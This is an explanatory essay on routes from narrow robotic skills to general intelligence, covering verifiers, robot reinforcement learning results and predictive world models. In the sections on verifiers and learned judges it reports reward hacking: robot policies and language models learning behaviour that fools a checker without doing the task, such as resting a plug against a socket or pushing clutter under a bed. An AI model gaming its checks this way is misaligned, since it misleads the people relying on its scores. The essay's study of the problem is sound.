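# Routes from narrow robotic skills to general machine intelligence

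## The proposal and the terms needed to state it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can handle most kinds of problems people solve, including language, mathematics, planning, science and physical work. Much of the effort to build one starts from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Some engineers and forecasters think general intelligence could instead develop from robots that learn narrow physical jobs where success is easy to check, such as driving or packing boxes. The robots would need to share a model that predicts the effects of their actions.

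An unusually explicit version of this idea appeared in the early 2020s as a comment on an online forum, under a post about warning signs for Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of "transformative AI" (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The commenter began by observing that in driving, logistics, manufacturing, mining, farming and most cleaning and construction, a computer can simulate the direct consequences of a robot's actions and score them immediately. Each movement is also a small experiment, since the robot can learn about cause and effect by comparing the results of different actions.

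The route then has seven steps. Driverless cars become reliable enough to deploy in large numbers, and several companies succeed with them. Some of those companies adapt their driving software to other robots. Revenue rises sharply. The money pays for larger arrays of chips, better algorithms and shared software components, each of which learns from every robot in the world that uses it. Automating a new task then takes hours. An engineer imports recordings of a person doing the job, licenses a few hundred ready-made modules and fits them together with help from automated tools. Eventually, machines can mine the materials, make the parts and build more machines. If that has not yet transformed the world, the same systems design robots for places people have barely explored, such as the lunar surface or the nanoscale. If that also falls short, the infrastructure "will provide the pieces for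 future work to develop true AGI".

The commenter called the robots in this story "dumb" agents. In the example, one module turns camera images into a list of objects, another estimates the risk of collision, another lays out possible paths, and a last step picks the path with the highest dollar value. General intelligence appears only at the seventh step, and the commenter did not describe how future researchers would assemble the pieces.

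George Hotz, whose company comma.ai makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, has sketched part of the same route. Writing as geohot (2022), he imagined a day when someone could install openpilot on any robot and it would learn to control that machine. He thought simple rewards for standing or moving would be enough at first. Moving openpilot to a different robot would be a change of embodiment, the field's term for the particular body, sensors and motors through which a system acts.

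### A robot arm and a dishwasher

A household example introduces most of the other terms. A robot arm on a kitchen counter, with a two-finger gripper, one camera overhead and another at the wrist, has to move dirty dishes from the counter into the racks of a dishwasher. Several times a second, its computer receives an observation, which consists of the two camera images and the arm's joint angles, and turns it into an action, such as "move the gripper three centimetres left and begin to close it". The learned rule that does this is the policy. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes the general case as a mapping from observations, the robot's state and an optional task description to an action or a sequence of actions.

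The most direct way to get a policy is to demonstrate the job. A person steers the arm by remote control through several hundred loads while the computer records what the cameras see and how the arm moves. Imitation learning then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded movements. The simplest form, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation as a question and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the objective that large robot models typically use, which is to adjust the network so that the recorded movements become as probable as possible, given the accompanying observation and instruction.

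That objective doesn't measure whether the dishes end up in the rack. If the demonstrator often knocked bowls against the door, the arm will tend to knock them too. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* covers two ways to address this. Engineers can filter or weight the demonstrations by how well they turned out, or they can use inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the demonstrator's goal (plates upright, none touching) so that a policy can achieve it through different movements.

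In reinforcement learning, the arm makes an attempt, a verifier scores it, and training makes the actions that led to a good score more likely. A verifier is any procedure that determines from sensors, simulation or human judgement whether an attempt succeeded. Here it might be a camera check that gives one point if every plate stands unbroken in a slot after the gripper has withdrawn, and zero otherwise. Such a check can be wrong, since a hairline crack may not show on camera. Training aims to maximise the expected value of the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives at step 100 counts for about 0.37 and the same point at step 200 for about 0.14, so the quicker of two successful loads gets the higher return.

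An arm that learns this way may discover a grip that no demonstrator used, but it will break many dishes first. This is one reason engineers move much of the practice into simulation, where a program computes how a virtual arm, plates and rack would move. Thousands of copies of the arm can practise at once, and scoring is easy because the program already holds the exact position of every plate. The weakness of simulation is that it may not match the real kitchen, where plates are wet and racks stick. geohot accepted that a robot could learn in a simulated humanoid body if the simulator was extremely good.

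Suppose someone asks the arm to put the blue mug on the top rack. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) divides current policies into specialised ones, which go from vision to movement for particular jobs, and generalist vision-language-action models. A specialised policy with no language input cannot use the request. To build a vision-language-action model, developers take a network that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. The model therefore has a usable notion of "blue" and "mug" before it moves anything. Kadam (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, counts Google DeepMind's RT-2 as the first such model. Most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, though a newer group with under a billion runs on consumer graphics cards.

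So far the arm has not had to predict anything about the dishes, because a policy can go straight from image to movement. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the observed situation will change, given an action. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes a world model as taking the current observation and a candidate action and predicting either the next observation or the next state, which might be a list of object positions and speeds. With such a model, the arm could compare two ways of picking up a wine glass before trying either, and reject a grip that would tip it over.

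According to *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026), predictions of physical interaction must capture how the point of contact, the object's position and orientation, and the state of the gripper affect what happens next. The paper writes its prediction as p(I₁…I_H | I₀, a₀…a_{H−1}), the probability of the next H video frames given the present frame and a planned sequence of movements. In its dataset, the gripper's position, its angle and the moment it closes vary between attempts so that the training data also includes failed grasps. A model trained only on examples of glasses being picked up successfully would have little basis for predicting what happens when the fingers close too early.

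People stretch the term "world model". The definition in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) excludes object detectors, which do not model change over time, and policies that make no explicit prediction. A vision-language-action model is therefore not automatically a world model, though some newer systems, known as world action models, couple the choice of movement to a prediction of what the robot will observe. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a plausible predicted future does not show that the prediction follows the action faithfully or helps with a decision. For example, a model could produce a convincing video of a glass rising safely from the counter whatever the gripper did, and that video would not help the robot choose a movement.

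### Three grades of generality

The robot arm starts with a narrow skill, loading one dishwasher from one counter with one household's plates. It could become more general in three very different senses, and much of the disagreement about robots and AGI comes from switching between them.

One kind of generality is breadth within a single skill. A robot arm with this breadth could load any dishwasher, in any kitchen, in poor light, with crockery it had never handled. Even this is demanding, and its equivalent in driving is Level 5 on SAE International's automation scale, which requires a car to drive itself wherever and whenever a typical human driver could. High scores under familiar conditions do not establish such breadth. Kadam reviews evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene.

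General physical competence is the ability to do most physical tasks a person could do, in unfamiliar places, with little or no new training. A robot with this ability could load a dishwasher, change a bicycle tyre, make a bed and plaster a wall. To test for it, researchers need held-out tasks, which they deliberately keep out of training, because success at a task the robot has practised is little evidence that it can do new ones.

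General intelligence here covers most kinds of problems people solve, including physical work. A generally intelligent machine should therefore be able to learn to drive, for example. The proposal depends on the harder inference, from a narrow skill to general intelligence, even though a machine can drive without being generally intelligent.

The border between the two wider grades is slightly blurred. Finding the source of a leak under an old sink is physical work, but it also takes diagnosis and some planning. Still, the widest grade includes many tasks that no amount of plumbing would obviously teach a machine to do, such as proving a theorem or drafting a contract.

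### Four claims, and a fifth about money

With these terms the expectation comes apart into four claims.

1. Robots can master checkable tasks. Where a verifier can tell success from failure, enough training makes a robot reliable at the job.
2. A shared predictive model carries skill between tasks. What a robot learns about the consequences of its actions in one job makes it better, or quicker to train, at another.
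3. Enough shared skill becomes general physical competence. As more tasks and more robots feed the model, it comes to support most physical work, including tasks that nobody trained it on.
4. That competence extends to other kinds of thinking. Through what it learned in mastering physical work, the system becomes capable at language, mathematics, planning and science.

For the kitchen arm, claim 1 means that it learns to load dishes reliably. Claim 2 means that what it learns about how plates tip and slide helps another robot stack supermarket shelves. Researchers call this transfer, meaning a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Transfer can also be negative, in which case the dish training would make the second robot worse at stacking shelves.

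The forum version only partly matches this list. Reliable driverless cars are an instance of claim 1, and adapting their software to other machines depends on something like claim 2, although the commenter had in mind a library of shared components more than a single predictive model. The step at which automating a task takes hours resembles claim 3 but is weaker. If every new job still needs its own recordings and a few hours of set-up, the result could be an economy full of narrow systems, with no machine that can cope in an unfamiliar house.

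Several of the seven steps are about money, and they rest on a fifth claim, that revenue from narrow robots will pay for the research, chips and factories from which general intelligence later comes. This claim is independent of the chain. It requires robots good enough to sell, but it could hold even if skill never passed from one robot to another, because the profits could fund language models or a method nobody has yet thought of. Claims 1 to 4 could also all be true of a robot in a publicly funded laboratory that never earned anything. In the commenter's last step, "pieces" could mean learned abilities that add up to a mind, which is claim 4, or chips, data and software tools that happen to be useful to whoever builds one, which fits the fifth claim.

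### How the chain can break at one link

The conclusion needs all four claims, but each could fail while the others hold. Claim 1 would fail if the arm kept breaking at least one glass in fifty, which no household would accept, even if its imperfect model still gave the shelf-stacker a useful start. Claim 2 would fail if robots became excellent at loading dishwashers and stacking shelves but had to learn each new job from nothing. Claim 3 would fail if skill transferred readily among kitchen tasks but not much further, so that even after a million hours, more practice with crockery didn't help with plastering. Only claim 4 would fail if a robot could do every physical job in a house but was no better at algebra than before it started.

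A reader can find each claim likely and still find it unlikely that all of them hold. For example, if a reader gives claim 1 a probability of 80%, and gives each later claim 80% assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is about 41%. These numbers are invented, and a reader with good reason to give each claim 95% would get about 81%.

Claim 4 says that training on physical work causes gains in other kinds of thinking. It needs a more careful reading than the other claims because developers now build robots with vision-language-action models, which already have a knowledge of language from the web. If a kitchen robot can discuss recipes or solve equations, it may have had that ability before its physical training. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing the trained network with the same network before that training, or with a similar one that received the same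 amount of training on something else.

The chain is also a claim about one sufficient route, so someone can accept all four claims in it and still expect general intelligence to arrive sooner through text, with capable robots following. The four claims do not depend on the stronger view that a machine must have a body, or a world model, before it can be generally intelligent.

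## Physical tasks whose success can be checked

Claim 1 is that a robot can become reliable at any job where a verifier can tell success from failure. How much physical work this covers depends on how many jobs have a usable verifier. A physical task is verifiable for training if it meets three conditions. First, sensors or people can observe the end state that counts as success. Second, the score arrives soon after the actions that earned it, so training can credit the right ones. Third, the robot can repeat the attempt with little time and money, including what it takes to reset the scene and replace whatever a failed attempt breaks.

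| Task | End state | Delay before the score | Cost of another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | Observable: position in the bay, any contact | About a minute | Low in an empty car park, high between other people's cars |
| Inserting a plug | Observable: a lamp lights | Almost none | Low, apart from wear on the socket |
| Folding a shirt | Mostly observable, though neatness takes judgement | A few minutes | Low: the shirt only needs crumpling again |
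| Tidying a room | Partly observable: it depends on the owner's wishes and on what is inside the cupboards | Minutes to hours | Moderate: someone has to make a new, realistic mess |
| Caring for a patient | Poorly observable: comfort and recovery show only in part | Hours to months | Very high: failures injure, and a patient has no reset |

Whether a task's success can be checked depends on how success is defined as well as on the task itself. Tidying becomes easy to check if the rule is that a camera detects nothing on the floor, but a robot could then meet that rule by pushing everything under the bed. Driving is harder to check than parking because a car can arrive on time after nearly hitting a cyclist.

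In Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says most people would let a child try washing dishes without constant supervision, but nobody would let one learn to drive that way, because mistakes on the road are so hard to undo. He adds that a badly folded T-shirt is obvious and the robot can fold it again, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. The forum proposal's first step, driverless cars, is therefore one of the harder cases under the third condition.

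### Why mathematics and code are easier

A computer can test thousands of candidate programs, discard them all and start again from an identical copy, but when a robot spills coffee, someone has to clean the counter before the next attempt. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 robot verifiers and gives four reasons why physical checking is harder. Developers usually have to infer success from imperfect sensor readings, and each test of a policy takes physical time. They often need a verdict before the task ends, because one wrong movement can damage the hardware. Performance also comes in degrees, so a pass or fail result loses information about progress, safety and quality.

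Checkers for language models make mistakes too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the usual objective for training a language model against an automatic checker as maximising the expected value of R(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, and R is 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise. A separate variable, c(x, y), is 1 only if the response is correct. Training increases R, and the paper calls a response with R = 1 and c = 0 a hack. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can learn to produce such responses without access to the checker's source code, because repeated rewards are enough. The same gap between R and c exists in robotics, and there someone may also have to inspect the actual object to find out c.

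### Practice in simulation

In simulation, the verifier often tests the final state, such as whether a mug's centre lies inside a tray. Wan and colleagues' SimpleVLA-RL trains a vision-language-action model with this pass-or-fail result as its only reward. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, with some randomness in its movements, and the verifier scores each one. The program then subtracts the group's average from every score. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, and the updated model makes a new group of attempts.

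If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25 before any rescaling. If all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the group provides no learning signal. For a policy that succeeds 2% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups. Reinforcement learning on robots therefore usually starts from a policy that is already partly competent from training on demonstrations. SimpleVLA-RL started with only one demonstration per task in simulation, and reinforcement learning then brought the policy close to perfect performance.

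A policy that works in simulation can fail on a real robot if the simulator gets friction or the stiffness of a cable wrong, or if its images differ from what a camera records. The verifier may also stop working. Wan and colleagues conclude that exact tests of the end state are possible only in simulation, because a camera system can only estimate where an object such as a mug is, and that checking the same outcome on a real robot needs a different verifier.

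A common remedy for the first two problems is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass, lighting and other properties during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions that should include the real ones. It can't add effects that the simulator leaves out, such as jam making a plate stick to the rack. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the complexity of physical environments. Their company has a commercial stake in real-world data, but their argument weakens the forum commenter's assumption that a computer can simulate the direct consequences of most physical work. That assumption is more plausible for rigid parts on a conveyor than for wet cloth or loose soil.

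### Practice on real robots: Recap

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained a large vision-language-action model through practice on real robots. The model is called π∗0.6 and the training method Recap. After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, the method improves one task at a time:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the chosen task.
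2. Robots attempt the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many time steps remain before success. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty.
4. The program works out the advantage of each stretch of movement, which is how much better it went than the value function predicted.
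5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached. When the robot is working, it receives the positive label and so produces the better kind of movement.

The fourth step uses the single judgment of success or failure at the end of an attempt to score individual movements. Suppose the value function predicts 300 remaining steps at one moment and 220 a second later. The robot takes 50 steps a second, so the estimate has fallen by 80 in 50 steps, which gives an advantage of +30. If the estimate had fallen only to 280, the advantage would be −30. The developers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data is labeled positive. Corrections by the operator are always labeled positive.

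Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making a double espresso with a commercial machine. The most informative baseline is the same model after step 1, before it has practised. Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour over that baseline for espresso and for a varied laundry task. The laundry task included eleven kinds of garment, but the team measured this result on button-up shirts. Failures fell by about half. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For espresso, the final rate was just above 90%, so half as many failures imply a starting rate of about 80%. Most of the increase in output must therefore have come from speed.

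The espresso policy's gains took 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with human corrections. A simpler task with T-shirts and shorts gives better evidence about the effect of practice alone, because its data included no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots raised completions per hour by about 50%. Two other training methods did worse on the same data: advantage-weighted regression, which mostly imitates the better stretches, and proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

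In another test, the team required a T-shirt's collar to face up and started from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. In the main text, the team attributes this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the success came from practice alone.

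### A second study, with more baselines

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used a different algorithm on eight real manipulation tasks, including flipping a toy egg, pocketing a pool ball, putting a flower in a bottle and plugging in a string of lights. It started with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, fine-tuned on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task. At each decision, the model generates eight short sequences of movement, and a small network produces an adjusted version of each. A critic, a network that estimates the eventual reward, then picks the best of the sixteen. All three networks keep training as the robot makes more attempts.

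Before practice, the robot succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 trials per task. After an average of 19 minutes of practice data, it succeeded in all 30 trials on each of the eight tasks. HG-DAgger, a method that trains only by imitating human corrections, averaged 22.1 successes. On the four tasks with additional baselines, DSRL, which steers a frozen model by adjusting its random inputs, averaged 19 successes.

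HIL-SERL, which trains a small policy from scratch, averaged 5.5 on those four tasks, although it had been highly reliable in its developers' evaluations. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the much wider range of starting positions in their own tests. With extra practice, HIL-SERL reached 27 out of 30 at picking up a cube and 13 out of 30 at the pool shot. A method can evidently master a checkable task and still fail at it when the conditions vary more.

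The 19 minutes do not include time spent on demonstrations, and in three of the eight tasks a person had to reset the scene after every attempt. An operator also corrected the robot during training, although in follow-up tests on the cube and the egg, a version trained without corrections still reached 30 out of 30 after more practice. Thirty successes in a row are a strong result, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

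Other results are less complete. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) kept the large model frozen and trained small networks on top of it for four precise tasks, including inserting chargers and Ethernet plugs. Practice made the hardest stretch of a task up to three times faster, but success at installing a screw rose only from 20% to 65%. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Levine notes that most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations.

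Together, these studies are good evidence for claim 1 when the task lasts seconds or minutes, the setting is prepared, and the success rule is chosen in advance. They support the forum commenter's list, which included all mining and agriculture and most construction, much less strongly.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose a verifier marks 95% of successful attempts as successes and also marks 5% of failures as successes. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the share of rewarded attempts that are really failures is

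0.05(1 − p) / [0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)].

Suppose a verifier judges 95% of successes and 95% of failures correctly. If a policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, a thousand attempts contain 200 successes, of which the verifier accepts 190, and 800 failures, of which it accepts 40. About 17% of the rewarded attempts are then false successes. If the policy succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, the verifier accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, and about 72% of the rewarded attempts are false. The share rises, even though the verifier is equally accurate in both cases, because the weaker policy produces far more failures for each success.

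This is another reason to begin with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues fine-tune a policy until it succeeds at least about 40% of the time before starting reinforcement learning. At that success rate, the verifier in the example would give about 7% of its rewards to failures. Their actual success detectors were over 95% accurate, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were missed successes and how many were accepted failures.

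A high share of false rewards doesn't necessarily teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of successes, and every failure has the same 5% chance of being accepted. The expected score is then 0.05 + 0.90p, where p is the policy's true success rate, so the score still rises whenever the policy improves. The errors make learning noisier and slower but don't change its direction.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a camera can't distinguish an inserted plug from one resting against the socket, and one failure in twenty is of this second kind. A verifier that accepts all of these failures and no others is wrong on only 5% of failures. A robot that learns to rest the plug against the socket every time will score 100%, while one that inserts it every time will score 95%, so training will favour the first. Such a gap can arise with the rule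 Dong and colleagues used for the cube task. It gives the reward when the gripper rises above a certain height while partly closed, so lifting a different object of similar width might also count.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures a related effect without any training. A policy proposes N candidate actions, and a verifier picks the one with the highest predicted reward. In one group of safety tasks, with a verifier that overestimated how strongly the scene would respond to movements, raising N from 30 to 75 cut safe completions from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18%. In a soda-handover task, with noise in the verifier's output, raising N from 5 to 75 cut completions from 50% to 10%. The study selected these cases because they showed the effect clearly. Across all its cases, raising N with a perfect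 verifier increased safe completions from 43.8% to 49.8%.

### Is every movement an experiment?

A robot that chooses its own actions is closer to running an ordinary experiment than a natural experiment, which is what the forum commenter called each robotic manipulation. The term "natural experiment" usually refers to one in which circumstances outside the researcher's control vary the cause. An ordinary experiment is potentially more informative.

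Passive recordings can mislead a robot because the demonstrator chose each action for a reason. Suppose half of all sockets are stiff and half are loose. On a stiff socket, a hard push succeeds 60% of the time and a gentle push 20%. On a loose one, a gentle push succeeds 95% of the time and a hard push 80%, because pushing hard sometimes bends a pin. A skilled demonstrator can feel the difference and pushes hard only on stiff sockets. The recordings will then show 60% success for hard pushes and 95% for gentle ones, and a robot that can't detect stiffness may wrongly conclude that it should always push gently.

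If the robot instead chooses between the two pushes at random, hard pushes succeed 70% of the time and gentle ones 57.5%. This difference of 12.5 percentage points correctly measures the average effect of pushing harder, because the choice no longer depends on the socket. The natural-experiment argument is right about this. More recordings from the same demonstrator would not fix the problem, because the demonstrator's choices would still depend on the socket.

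But stiffness is still a hidden variable. A robot that matched its push to the socket would succeed 77.5% of the time, while one that has learned only the average effect stays at 70%. It could do better with a force sensor, or by pushing lightly first and remembering how the plug moved. Amin and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that what the robot observes is enough to predict what happens next, but they note that this isn't true in general. Two cartons can look identical while only one has a damp base that will tear.

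A robot's practice also differs from a random trial. Recap explores mostly by making small variations on what the policy already does, so very different actions remain largely untested. Human corrections bring back the original problem, because operators step in when an attempt is already going badly. A real robot also can't try both pushes on the same socket in exactly the same condition. A simulator can restore the scene perfectly and try both, but the result depends on the simulator's rules, which may differ from those of the kitchen.

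### Judges for less tidy tasks

An obvious objection to claim 1 is that the approach it describes would make robots good only at jobs that were already narrow. It is easy to check whether a robot has plugged in a lamp because so few outcomes count as success. If only such tasks can be checked, mastering all of them would still leave out much of housework and nearly all of the work of caring for people.

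Defenders can reply that a verifier needn't be a simple rule. A person can judge whether a folded shirt or a tidy room is good enough, and Recap already depends on such judgements. But this approach requires labour and robot time. Each round of box assembly used 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or as much as 160 hours of robot time for one job, and a person had to label the results.

Learned judges are a less expensive way to check success. A vision-language model can estimate progress from a video of an attempt, which provides a score before a long task is finished. However, these judges make serious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) examines Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed partly to estimate robots' progress. The model gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot successfully opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one that ended with a toy monkey held above the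 towel it was supposed to be on.

Robot policies can learn to exploit such mistakes during training. When *SOLE-R1* (2026) used general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to provide the reward, policies often learned behaviour that raised predicted progress without completing the task. The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects and gave credit when things were merely close together or lined up. The paper's own specialised judge more often failed in a safer way, in which it identified the attempt as unsuccessful but gave a signal too flat or noisy to learn from.

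Wan and colleagues find the same trade-off across their survey. As verdicts come earlier, more often and with less effort, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the robot did the job. Occasional errors tend to average out when developers use the verdicts to filter a fixed set of recordings, but a policy in training keeps exploring and may reach a situation that the learned judge always gets wrong. Periodic human checks can catch this, but they require some of the labour that the judge was meant to save.

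Better judges help tasks meet the first two conditions much more than the third. An experienced nurse could assess whether a robot had moved a frail patient well, and a model trained as a judge might eventually approximate that assessment, but the robot still couldn't be allowed to drop patients while it practised. It would have to learn such tasks from demonstrations, simulation or safer work, and be reliable before its first unsupervised attempt.

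## How robots learn and use predictive world models

Claim 2 says that a shared predictive model carries skill from one task to another. The model is a probability distribution over what happens next:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the robot's action, and sₜ₊₁ is the state one step later. It has to be a distribution because the same action can have different results. If the kitchen arm lifts a wet plate by its rim, the model might give a 90% chance that the plate rises with the gripper and a 10% chance that it slips. Because the robot never observes the whole state, in practice the model works from a summary of recent observations and actions.

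*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the next state as a function of the present state, the action and the surroundings. Only the reward depends on the goal. A plate tips in the same way whether the robot is washing it or stacking it, so a robot with a new goal could keep its predictive model and change only the reward. A policy, by contrast, takes the goal as an input and mixes knowledge of how plates behave with knowledge of what to do with them. The separation of prediction from goals is the main reason to expect claim 2 to hold, but a learned model is only an approximation. It may be accurate for the movements used in dishwashing and poor for those used in stacking.

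*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of predictive world models to Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation generated by its own network. Developers now build such models in four main ways.

### Latent dynamics and practice in imagination

A latent dynamics model compresses each image into a much smaller set of numbers, called a latent representation, and predicts how those numbers will change. The best-known family is Dreamer. One version learned by practising in the video game Minecraft and, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds there from scratch without human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded play, with no access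 to the game. Learning from recordings matters for robots because they can do damage while they practise.

Training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress video frames, and a second learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier ones and from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The second network learns by removing noise. The program mixes the true representation z with random noise,

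z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The network receives z̃ and the actions and estimates the clean z. In the basic case, training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. To predict a frame that doesn't exist yet, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network four times.

In the second phase, the network also learns to imitate the players and to predict when a task, such as making a pickaxe, has succeeded. The third phase is reinforcement learning in imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats. The reward predictor serves as the verifier and scores the imagined sequence. Because the policy could exploit errors in these predictions, a penalty discourages it from straying far from the imitated behaviour. When Dreamer 4 plays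 the real game, the policy acts directly, without searching through possible futures.

In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. A policy built on Gemma 3, a network pretrained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never obtained a diamond. Even before practice in imagination, a policy that started from the world model outperformed the one that started from Gemma 3. This result is more relevant to claim 2 because it suggests that learning to predict the game taught the network something useful for choosing actions. The comparison is flawed, however, because the world model learned from all the recorded play, while the Gemma policy learned only from the parts relevant to the tasks.

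Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings of actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the mouse and keyboard data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% of the improvement that the full data gave on one measure of image similarity, and all of it on another. If the same were true of physical work, developers could train a world model mostly on ordinary video, which is plentiful, and use scarce robot recordings only to connect it to a robot's movements. The team also trained the model on robot video, and people could steer an arm in the video it generated to flip over a bowl, but they were not controlling a real robot.

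### Prediction in representation space

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also predicts representations, but it isn't trained to reconstruct the image from them. The representations can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hides patches of a video, an encoder turns the visible part into a representation, and a predictor uses it to estimate the representation of the hidden part, called the target. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimate and the target. An encoder that produced identical numbers for every video would reduce this error to zero without learning anything. To prevent this, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training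 can't adjust directly, computes the targets.

This first stage involves no actions. For the second, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm. The predictor receives the current representation, the gripper's position and an action of seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. It estimates the representation a quarter of a second later. Training reduces the error of this estimate and of a second prediction made from the first. The recordings included failures, and the team used no information about the robot's task or whether it succeeded.

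### One planning cycle

V-JEPA 2 has no policy for the robot. It finds each action by searching for one whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. The search minimises

E(a₁…a_T) = ‖P(a₁…a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where z represents the present camera image, s is the gripper's position, P is the predicted representation after T actions, and z_goal represents the goal picture.

Suppose the kitchen arm is holding a plate that it has to move 12 cm to the right, and it plans three moves ahead. For simplicity, the score is the plate's predicted distance from the goal in centimetres.

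1. The program proposes sequences of moves at random, such as (2, 2, 2), (4, 4, 3) and (6, 6, 0).
2. The model predicts that the plate will end up at 6, 11 and 10 cm. In the last case, it predicts that the fast moves will make the plate slip back by 2 cm in the gripper.
3. The scores are 6, 1 and 2. The program keeps the best two sequences, draws new ones around their average, and repeats this until it settles on (4, 4, 4), with a score of 0.
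4. The arm executes only the first move, of 4 cm.
5. The camera shows that the wet plate has moved only 3 cm. The program starts a new search from there, with 9 cm to go.

This search is called the cross-entropy method. Assran and colleagues ran it with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and looked only one action ahead, which took 16 seconds per action. To give the robot a different job, they changed the goal picture and left the model as it was, which is a simple form of the mechanism in claim 2.

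In tests, the system controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In 20 attempts with each object, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. Octo, an imitation-learning policy pretrained on over a million robot recordings, succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box.

V-JEPA 2 predicted the effects of short movements well enough to control a robot in a new room, but people had already divided the pick-and-place task into stages. For each attempt, they supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

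### Generating video from actions

An action-conditioned video model predicts future camera frames. It typically learns by removing noise, as Dreamer 4 does, with the error measured on the video or a compressed version of it. According to *From World Models to World Action Models*, developers use such models to plan, to evaluate policies and to produce synthetic training data. When planning, the robot chooses its action through the same kind of search described earlier.

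Assran and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's video model Cosmos on robot recordings from the same source and used it for planning in one of the two laboratories. Each entry below is the success rate over ten attempts.

| Task | Octo (imitation) | Cosmos (video) | V-JEPA 2 (representations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
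| Pick and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Choosing each action with Cosmos took four minutes, even with only 80 candidates per round, so a single pick-and-place attempt would have taken more than an hour. V-JEPA 2 used ten times as many candidates, and Cosmos's smaller search may explain part of the gap. The team believed that nobody had previously reported controlling a robot with a Cosmos model, and later adaptations may do better.

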